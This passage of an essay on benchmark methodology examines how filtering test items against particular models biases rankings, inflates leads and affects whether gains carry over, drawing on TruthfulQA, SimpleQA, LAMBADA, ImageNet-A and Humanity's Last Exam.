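Both interpretations are probably partly right. Scores bunched near chance would explain why the rankings were so unstable on MultiNLI and SNLI, and low annotator agreement on the remaining items would add to the noise. But neither explains why models consistently lost rank under their own filter. A builder can estimate the noise by splitting a filtered set into random halves and ranking the models on each. If the two rankings differ about as much as rankings from sets of that size built with different filter models, the choice of filter model matters little.

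Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two sets that people had written to fool particular models. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models tested scored at chance on these rounds and the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy of RoBERTa-Large on different data from the copy the writers faced, so the weakness again carried over between copies. AdversarialQA is a set of reading questions written to fool three different models, and the questions written against stronger models were harder for all the models tested. Only two of the models that writers had tried to fool were among the 18 tested, so these results are much weaker evidence about rankings than the filtering experiments.

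### Name-counting readers on Who-did-What

A filter can also change how models rank even if it doesn't use any of those models. This may have happened with the four neural readers that Onishi and colleagues tested on Who-did-What.

| Reader | CNN | Who-did-What | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention Reader | 74% | 57% | −17 |
| Stanford Reader | 73% | 64% | −9 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 70% | 57% | −13 |
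| Attentive Reader | 63% | 53% | −10 |

The Gated-Attention Reader led on CNN, but the Stanford Reader led by seven points on Who-did-What. Onishi and colleagues point out that the two readers whose scores fell most, Gated-Attention and Attention Sum, directly use how often each candidate occurs in the passage. This helps on CNN, but the filter for Who-did-What had removed most of the benefit of choosing the most frequent name. If this explanation is right, the ranking changed because the filter lowered the scores of models that relied on a shortcut, as the builders intended.

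However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because CNN also has a different kind of question and many more choices. On Who-did-What, Onishi and colleagues replaced names with codes, as CNN does, for the Attentive and Stanford readers, but not for the two readers whose scores fell most. The ranking also depends on the version of each reader. Kaushik and Lipton later trained a Gated-Attention Reader that scored 67.0% on Who-did-What, which would have put it ahead of the Stanford Reader.

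A better test would use only Who-did-What, where the most frequent name is the right answer to about a third of the questions. If the Gated-Attention and Attention Sum readers rely more on frequency than the other readers do, they should show a larger difference in accuracy between those questions and the rest.

### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl argue that filtering gives researchers a bad incentive. A new model can lead on a filtered test by making fewer errors than the filter model or just by making different ones, because the test no longer includes the items that the filter model solved and the new model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl call models that lead just by making different errors "different without being better". Researchers could even exploit this, for example by training a model only on text that the filter model had not seen.

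Filtering with a panel of models may not solve the problem. The table extends the example at the start of this section to a panel of three models and an outsider, each scoring 80% on the same 1,000 items. In one case, all their errors are independent. In the other, all four models miss the same 100 items, and their other errors are independent.

| Items kept | Independent errors: items | Panel member | Outsider | Half of errors shared: items | Panel member | Outsider |
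|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by a single filter model | 200 | 0% | 80% | 200 | 0% | 44% |
| Missed by any of the three | 488 | 59% | 80% | 368 | 46% | 65% |
| Missed by at least two | 104 | 31% | 80% | 131 | 8% | 21% |
| Missed by all three | 8 | 0% | 80% | 101 | 0% | 1% |

Filtering with a panel of three models affects those three equally, but a model outside the panel scores highest under every filtering rule. When the models' errors are independent, keeping only the items that all three fail is no fairer than filtering with one model. The same rule works much better when the models share errors, because nearly all the items it keeps are also hard for the outside model. But every model then scores close to zero, so the test can't rank them and will be useful only once better models appear.

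The rule that keeps an item if any panel member misses it becomes fairer as the panel grows, but it also removes fewer items. With ten independent models, a model outside the panel would lead a panel member by only about two points, but the filter would keep 89% of the items. A panel therefore weakens Bowman and Dahl's objection but does not fully answer it. It works best when nearly all models find the remaining items hard.

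Builders can check a panel for bias by testing models from outside it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused to answer. Refusing is the right response, so any bias would favour the panel. The builders compared 15 models from the five families with three general-purpose models from outside them, and also checked whether the exact version used as a filter had an advantage.

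Such a comparison cannot by itself separate bias from a real difference in ability, since models from the panel's families may be better or worse than the others. Scoring both groups on a control set would help. If models from other families lead by two points on the control set and by ten on the filtered set, the filter probably accounts for most of the extra eight points.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, made it possible to check for this kind of bias. They wrote questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They tried the questions on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and dropped those it answered correctly in repeated samples, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, without testing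 them on the model.

TruthfulQA reports average truthfulness scores for all 817 questions and for the unfiltered ones, so readers can calculate the scores on the filtered questions.

| Model | Unfiltered | Filtered (calculated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, with the prompt used for filtering | 28.4 | 14.4 | −14.0 |
| Largest GPT-3, average of five other prompts | 38.8 | 33.7 | −5.1 |
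| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 25.8 | 21.7 | −4.1 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 31.6 | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.8 | 28.8 | −9.0 |
| Average of ten models from other families | 36.0 | 34.2 | −1.9 |

The filter model lost far more than the models from other families. Most of its loss seems to come from the prompt, because it lost only about five points on average with other prompts. The filter is therefore a model with a particular prompt, and builders should record both. The loss can also be large for a model that took no part in the filtering, since the smallest GPT-3 lost nine points.

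The bias was large enough to change a ranking. On all the questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 20.9 and the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 23.6. On the unfiltered questions, the largest scored higher, with 28.4 to the smaller version's 25.8. Both gaps are under three points, so either could be due to chance. The change in ranking affects only part of the paper's main finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. On the unfiltered questions, truthfulness still falls from 37.8 for the smallest GPT-3 to 25.8 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, and the largest models in the GPT-Neo/J family also do worse than the smallest.

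The unfiltered questions are not a true control set, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning which questions fooled the model. If that knowledge led them to write questions that were harder for GPT-3 in particular, the bias is larger than the table shows.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set out to write new questions equivalent to TruthfulQA's, to test whether models did better on the public ones. They could not reproduce the filtered part because the GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues had used was no longer available, so they worked only with unfiltered questions. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The unfiltered part avoids the bias against GPT-3, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between older and newer models.

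Attempts to repair the questions have focused on writing flaws, and fixing those would not show how the filter had affected the ranking. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), language models rewrote TruthfulQA items to remove such flaws. The share of items with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the rewriting introduced new flaws into more than half of the revised items, according to an automatic checker.

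### SimpleQA and its revision

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the question writing, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. The rule is lenient, since a question would still pass 34% of the time if each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right.

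Wei and colleagues also tested models from Anthropic, in case the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. The questions were therefore hard for another company's model too, but the comparison may still be unfair, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been on questions written without the filter. The ranking reverses if one counts only attempted questions. Claude attempted 65% and was right on 44.5% of those, while GPT-4o attempted 99% and was right on 38.0%.

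Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and balanced the topics. They also filtered with a panel of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred one that all three models had missed, and at the end they dropped 73 questions that all three had answered correctly. This last step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. (The scores combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones.)

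The average score of the 13 tested models hardly changed between the original set and the revision, because cleaning made the test easier and filtering made it harder. But individual scores moved in different directions. GPT-4o, one of the filter models, fell by 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are related to another filter model, fell by 4.0 and 4.4 points. DeepSeek R1, whose developer had no model in the filter panel, gained 1.4 points and passed Claude Opus 4, which had scored slightly higher on the original set.

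Bias against the panel would produce these changes, but other results fit that explanation less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point although its developer also had a model in the panel, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. The new mix of topics and the corrected answers could have helped some models more than others. The builders could separate these effects by publishing each model's score before and after the final filter, and by comparing the questions they preferred with questions chosen at random from the same groups of similar questions.

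### Confidence intervals for rankings

Even a fair filter leaves fewer items, which makes rankings less certain. To compare two models on the same items, it helps to count the items that only one of them solves. If *b* is the number that only the first solves, *c* the number that only the second solves, and *N* the size of the set, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly

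± 2√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

If model A solves 60 items that model B misses, and B solves 40 that A misses, A leads by 5.9 points on a set of 340 items. The interval is 5.8 points either way, so the lead is barely distinguishable from zero.

Comparing many models also tends to inflate the top score, because the model that comes first has usually had some good luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*. They draw thousands of random samples from a benchmark's tasks, allowing repeats within a sample, and rank all the models on each sample. They estimate the inflation from how far each sample's winner scores above its own result on the full benchmark, then adjust for sample size.

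On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The tied models each came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third-place model came first in 26%. The method puts 13 models in a leading group whose order is unclear. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

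The inflation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. A filter that removes three quarters of a pool could therefore double the inflation, if the models' results vary as much on the remaining items as before. For a filtered set, it is especially sensible to publish groups of models whose order is unclear rather than a strict ranking.

To check whether the filter or just the smaller set changed a ranking, a builder can compare the change with those caused by removing the same number of items at random. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* describes a similar analysis by Balepur and colleagues, in which removing badly written questions changed rankings more than random removal did. That filter looked for writing errors rather than items that simple models solve, but the same comparison works for both.

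None of these intervals accounts for bias against the filter model. In the example at the start of this section, the first model misses all 200 items, so resampling them always gives it a score of 0%. To include the filter's effect in the uncertainty, a builder has to resample the original pool, filter each sample again using new attempts, and repeat the process with different filter models. If that takes too much compute, the builder should at least mark the filter models and their close relatives in the published ranking, and report every model's score on a control set.

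## Finding out whether scores carry over to other data and later models

A model that gains 20 points on a filtered test has improved on the items the filter kept. To find out whether it has improved at the skill being tested, a researcher has to test it on unfiltered items from the same source and on other tests of that skill. Whether the filtered test will still be worth running in a few years is a separate question that depends on how well it distinguishes between the models of that time.

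### What a gain on the filtered items is worth in the pool

When a filtered set is simply part of a pool, the gain on the whole pool is

pool gain = *r* × (gain on kept items) + (1 − *r*) × (gain on removed items),

where *r* is the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps. Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 1,000 items, and two newer models both beat an older one by 30 points on them.

| Model | 800 removed items | 200 kept items | Whole pool |
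|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 98% | 30% | 84.4% |
| Newer model X | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Newer model Y | 88% | 60% | 82.4% |

X gains six points on the pool, while Y loses two. Their scores on the filtered set are identical, so telling them apart requires scores on the removed items or a control set.

LAMBADA, the word-prediction test made from novels, is an extreme case because *r* is so small. At most about 4% of ordinary passages would get through its filters, so raising accuracy on those passages from 0% to 49% adds no more than two points to a score on ordinary fiction.

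The neural readers that Chu and colleagues trained made almost exactly this gain. They choose their answer from the words in the passage.

| System | LAMBADA | Control set | Control items with the answer in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Reader | 21.7% | 7.0% | 49.3% |
| Attention Sum Reader | 41.4% | 8.5% | 60.2% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 45.4% | 8.8% | 62.5% |
| Gated-Attention Reader, extra features | 49.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
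| LSTM choosing any word | 0% | 21.9% | not reported |

The best reading-comprehension model beat the LSTM, an ordinary language model of the time, by 49 points on LAMBADA but lost to it by more than 12 points on the control set. No single model did well on both, and Chu and colleagues concluded that language modelling in general remained unsolved.

The last column shows that the readers' skill carried over to some unfiltered text. The four readers rank in the same order in every column. The strongest beats the weakest by 27 points on LAMBADA, 16 on the control items whose answer is in the passage, and 2 on the control set as a whole. The readers had learned something that applies to ordinary fiction, but only to the one passage in seven that contains its answer.

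Their accuracy also varied within LAMBADA. An annotator tagged 100 items by the kind of understanding they require. The best reader correctly answered 84% of the items that required keeping track of who was speaking, but only 21% of the 24 that required outside knowledge, such as the fact that explosions make noise. The annotator correctly answered 88% of those 24.

### LAMBADA and general language models

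Three years after LAMBADA appeared, language models not designed for it began to do well. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) reported that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages, scored 52.7% without any training on the task, compared with 19% for the best earlier language model. Many of GPT-2's mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. When OpenAI's researchers stopped it from answering with very common words, it scored 63.2%, about four points above the best specialised reader.

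GPT-3 scored 76.2% in 2020, or 86.4% when the prompt included worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. Google's PaLM reached 89.7% in 2022, also with examples. Chu and colleagues' annotator had scored 86%, so by then the test could measure little further improvement.

This history supports the argument by LAMBADA's builders that a model which understands language well should be able to pass the test. The models improved by training on large amounts of ordinary text, and GPT-2 also set records on most of the other language-modelling datasets that OpenAI tried. The same models therefore probably now do well on both LAMBADA and ordinary fiction, but neither OpenAI paper gives a score on LAMBADA's control set that would confirm this.

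The history is weaker evidence of whether the filter worked, because a model much stronger than the four used as filters might guess some of the words from the last sentence alone. Giving current models only the last sentence would easily settle this.

Some of the gain also came from the form of the test. Blocking common words raised GPT-2's score by more than ten points, and worked examples raised GPT-3's by ten, probably in part because they showed that the answer had to be a single final word. A language model that scores 0% on such a test may be failing to identify the task. Memorisation seems to have mattered less. GPT-3's developers found that much of LAMBADA had appeared in the model's training data, but its score on the items not found there was within half a point of its overall score.

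### Training on filtered data

The best-known evidence that filtering helps models on other tests concerns filtered training data, though it is easily mistaken for evidence about filtered tests. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite, the repeated filter, to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa on the full set, the filtered set and a random subset of the same size as the filtered one, then tested all three versions on data that other researchers had collected. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

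| Test | All of SNLI | Random subset | AFLite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in both sentences | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, second sentence is a run of words from the first | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, second sentence is a complete part of the first | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
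| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The large gains are on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" but does not imply that the actor danced. A model trained on a third of the data did better on HANS than one trained on all of it.

However, Le Bras and colleagues scored only the HANS items where the second sentence does not follow. A model that always answered "does not follow" would get 100% on these. AFLite left many more "neutral" items than "contradiction" items in SNLI, and HANS counts "neutral" as "does not follow", so the filtered training set may just have made RoBERTa more likely to give that answer. Scores on the other half of HANS, where the second sentence does follow, would show whether it did. The third HANS row is also uncertain, because results for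 the filtered version varied across runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

On the other tests, filtering made little difference compared with using all the data. Scores were about a point higher on logical reasoning and on word meanings, 2.7 points lower on sentence structure, and 1.5 lower on items with distracting additions. The random subset did best of the three on world knowledge. Overall, AFLite kept most of the full set's value with a third of the items, and helped a good deal against one shortcut.

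Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on either the full or the filtered SNLI, then trained it further on each round of ANLI. Starting from the filtered set raised the ANLI score from 58.5% to 65.1% in round one, from 48.3% to 49.1% in round two and from 50.1% to 52.8% in round three. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 test items, so the second gain could easily be chance. ANLI is not a neutral check either, because the model its writers were trying to fool in rounds two and three was also a RoBERTa.

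With photographs, filtering the training data did harm. The test was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older model, ResNet-50, had misclassified.

| Training data | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| AFLite subset, 40% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| Random subset, 40% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Training on the filtered subset scored one or two points higher than training on a random subset of the same size, but removing the other 60% of the data halved the score. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that removing data lowers scores less on language tasks because RoBERTa has already learned a lot from other text before it is trained on SNLI, while the image models are trained from scratch.

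None of this shows that filtering improves a *test*. Models should learn the right things from a training set, while scores on a test should be informative about the skill. Removing easy, repetitive items could help with either of these and harm the other.

### Whether filtered and ordinary tests agree

ImageNet-A is one of the few filtered tests that researchers have compared with their unfiltered counterparts across many models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison in a study of 204 models. Models that do better on ordinary ImageNet generally do better on ImageNet-A, but the size of the gain changes sharply near the accuracy of ResNet-50, the filter model. ImageNet-A scores barely rise with ordinary accuracy until models reach that level, after which each extra point of ordinary accuracy goes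 with several on ImageNet-A.

The filter should produce this bend. A model weaker than ResNet-50 tends to miss the same images ResNet-50 missed, so its score stays near zero even as it improves, while a stronger model gains mainly on images that were hard for ResNet-50. A large jump in scores on a filtered test may therefore mean only that models have surpassed the filter model, and the size of the jump doesn't reliably show how much they have improved in general.

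Results differ when a test set is replicated without filtering. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new ImageNet test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Since scores can drop sharply while rankings stay stable, the size of the drop alone doesn't show whether a filtered test is valid.

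Agreement between rankings is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Rankings on two reasoning benchmarks agreed, but rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as well. The findings held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

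A filtered reading test may rank models much as another reading test does only because both favour models that are strong at everything. To claim that it measures reading, the builder needs to show that it agrees better with reading tests than with, say, mathematics tests. Desai and colleagues check this by averaging a benchmark's correlations with tests of one skill, ignoring their signs, and subtracting its average correlation with tests of another. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

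Two tests may also agree partly because they share an answer format, such as multiple choice. When Desai and colleagues studied reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks together, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. This is a particular risk with filtered tests because builders often change the format as they filter, as MMLU-Pro's builders did.

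### Staying informative as models improve

Filtering is most justified when the old test no longer separates models. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Desai and colleagues set aside four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one.

However, removing solved items from a saturated test can widen one model's lead over another without making it more certain. Suppose that on 10,000 items, model A solves 30 that B misses, and B solves 10 that A misses. A leads by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval of about 0.13 points either way. If we then remove 9,500 items that both models solve, A leads by 4 points on the other 500, with an interval of 2.5 points either way. The lead and the interval both grow about 20 times, because both still depend on the same 40 items.

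Removing items that simple models solve makes the test much cheaper to run, but it adds information only if the builder spends the savings on more hard items. Humanity's Last Exam in effect did this by collecting new questions.

Humanity's Last Exam has stayed reasonably hard for newer models. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best score at release was 8.3% and that Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026. The exam's creators had thought 50% plausible by the end of 2025, so progress was roughly as fast as they expected. By August 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5.

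These figures are not a consistent series, because the set of questions varies. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, uses only the 2,158 questions without images. By November its index had adopted a set called HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Scores on that set may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

The starting score is the least informative figure, because GPT-4o was one of the models that screened the questions and so was bound to score close to zero. Some of the later rise would have appeared even if new models had been no better than GPT-4o, only different from it. A rise to more than half the questions is far too large for that to be the main explanation, but nobody knows how much of the first few points it accounts for. If the organisers still have the questions that the screening models solved, they could estimate this by running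 old and new models on a random sample of them.

A test with plenty of unsolved questions may not separate the leading models. In August the top three entries on the leaderboard scored 55.5%, 54.9% and 54.4%. All three were Claude models, two of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Sampling error on each score is about two points either way, which is more than the 1.1-point gap between first and third. The room for improvement is also smaller than the gap between these scores and 100%, because experts dispute about 15% of the recorded answers.

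### A filtered test that was nearly solved at release

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, took almost the opposite approach. Its questions are easy for people. One task, for example, is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The researchers started with seed questions that five models had gotten wrong at least once in 20 combined tries, then expanded them into families of four closely related questions, 544 in all.

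Because the filter was so lenient, it is unsurprising that the five best of the 18 models tested score 96% to 98% on a single try. If every model got a question wrong at random 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some seeds were therefore probably no harder for the models than many of the questions the filter rejected. The filter also used models from the spring, while the test came out in the autumn.

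Kelly and colleagues found useful differences between models on this nearly solved set by changing the scoring. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries. On this measure, the five best models average 85.8%, and 12 selected models range from 18.6% to 92.4%. If one success in the repeated tries is enough, the same 12 all score between 98.5% and 100%.

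If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The leading models' strict scores are much higher, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers across the models.

Builders facing a saturated test can require consistency instead of using a harsher filter. This keeps the easy items, so it does not select against skills that models already have. However, a consistency score measures how dependable a model is on simple tasks and does not help identify which model can solve the hardest ones.

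### Old failures quoted as current limits

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman warned that researchers often make language models sound weaker than they are. They commonly cite failures of old models as though they were limits of the technology. A leading example is a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, and the average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Papers kept citing this result as evidence about current systems long after newer models had become much more resistant to such distractions.

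Filtered tests are especially prone to this because their builders choose items that models have failed. "Language models score 0% on LAMBADA" was true of the models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016, but only on passages chosen because similar models had failed on them. By 2019 it was wrong by more than 50 points. The same mistake is easy to make with Humanity's Last Exam. The University of Sydney published an article titled "AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam" two weeks before the 48.4% score. The article dates GPT-4o's 2.7% to early 2025 and explains the screening, but a reader who remembers only the title and that number will greatly underestimate later models.

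*Humanity's First Exam* carries a similar risk because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. They rightly guard against it by reporting the high single-try scores alongside the failures.

Bowman's warning justifies reporting filtered scores carefully, but it is a weak reason to avoid building filtered tests, because saturated tests also mislead. A model that scores 98% on an old exam may still fail at much of what people want from it. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, argues convincingly that high scores on older benchmarks such as MMLU are no longer strong evidence of progress. It is sensible to report any filtered score with the date, the models used in the filter, and the evaluated model's score on unfiltered items.

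### A test of carry-over

A builder can measure carry-over directly by scoring later models on three sets: the filtered set, a control set from the same pool, and a set that other people wrote for the same skill without using a model to select items. All three need the same answer checks and scoring. The models should include at least two generations from each of several developers and exclude the filter models and their close relatives.

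Raw gains on the filtered set and the pool are hard to compare because the two differ in difficulty. The share of errors that a newer model eliminates is a better measure. In the example at the start of this section, model X cuts errors on the filtered set from 70% to 40%, a reduction of 43%. On the pool it cuts them from 15.6% to 9.6%, a reduction of 38%, so its progress carried over well. Model Y also eliminates 43% of the errors on the filtered set, but it makes more errors on the pool than the older model did.

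| Filtered set | Control set | Independent set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| improves | improves | improves | the models are better at the skill |
| improves | no change, with room to improve | no change | the gain is specific to what the filter selected |
| improves | improves | no change | the gain is specific to this source, or the models have seen the items |
| improves | no change, near the maximum | improves | the filtered set detects progress that the control set no longer can |

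The last row shows the best possible result for a filtered test, and the case where the test is most clearly worth having. Without the independent set, the builder could easily confuse this result with the one in the second row.

The sets need to be fairly large. A difference between two gains involves four scores, so with 1,000 items in each set, the difference can be off by about six points. Running both models on the same items usually reduces this error.

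For rankings, the builder should first check how consistently each set ranks the models, by ranking them on two random samples of its items and correlating the results. If that correlation is 0.7 for the filtered set and 0.9 for the independent one, the correlation between the two sets would be only about √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79, even if they measured exactly the same skill. A correlation of 0.75 would then be excellent, while 0.4 would suggest that the filtered set measures something else. Models from the same developer tend to have similar scores, so the builder should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families of models, as Desai and colleagues did.

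The builder should also include a test of a different skill in the same format, to see whether the filtered set agrees with it just as well. Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores on every item, so a builder only has to run some of the same models on a new test to compare the results. The comparison is more useful with a control set. If the control set agrees with other reading tests at 0.8 and the filtered set at 0.5, after allowing for noise, the filter has probably removed part of what made the pool a reading test.
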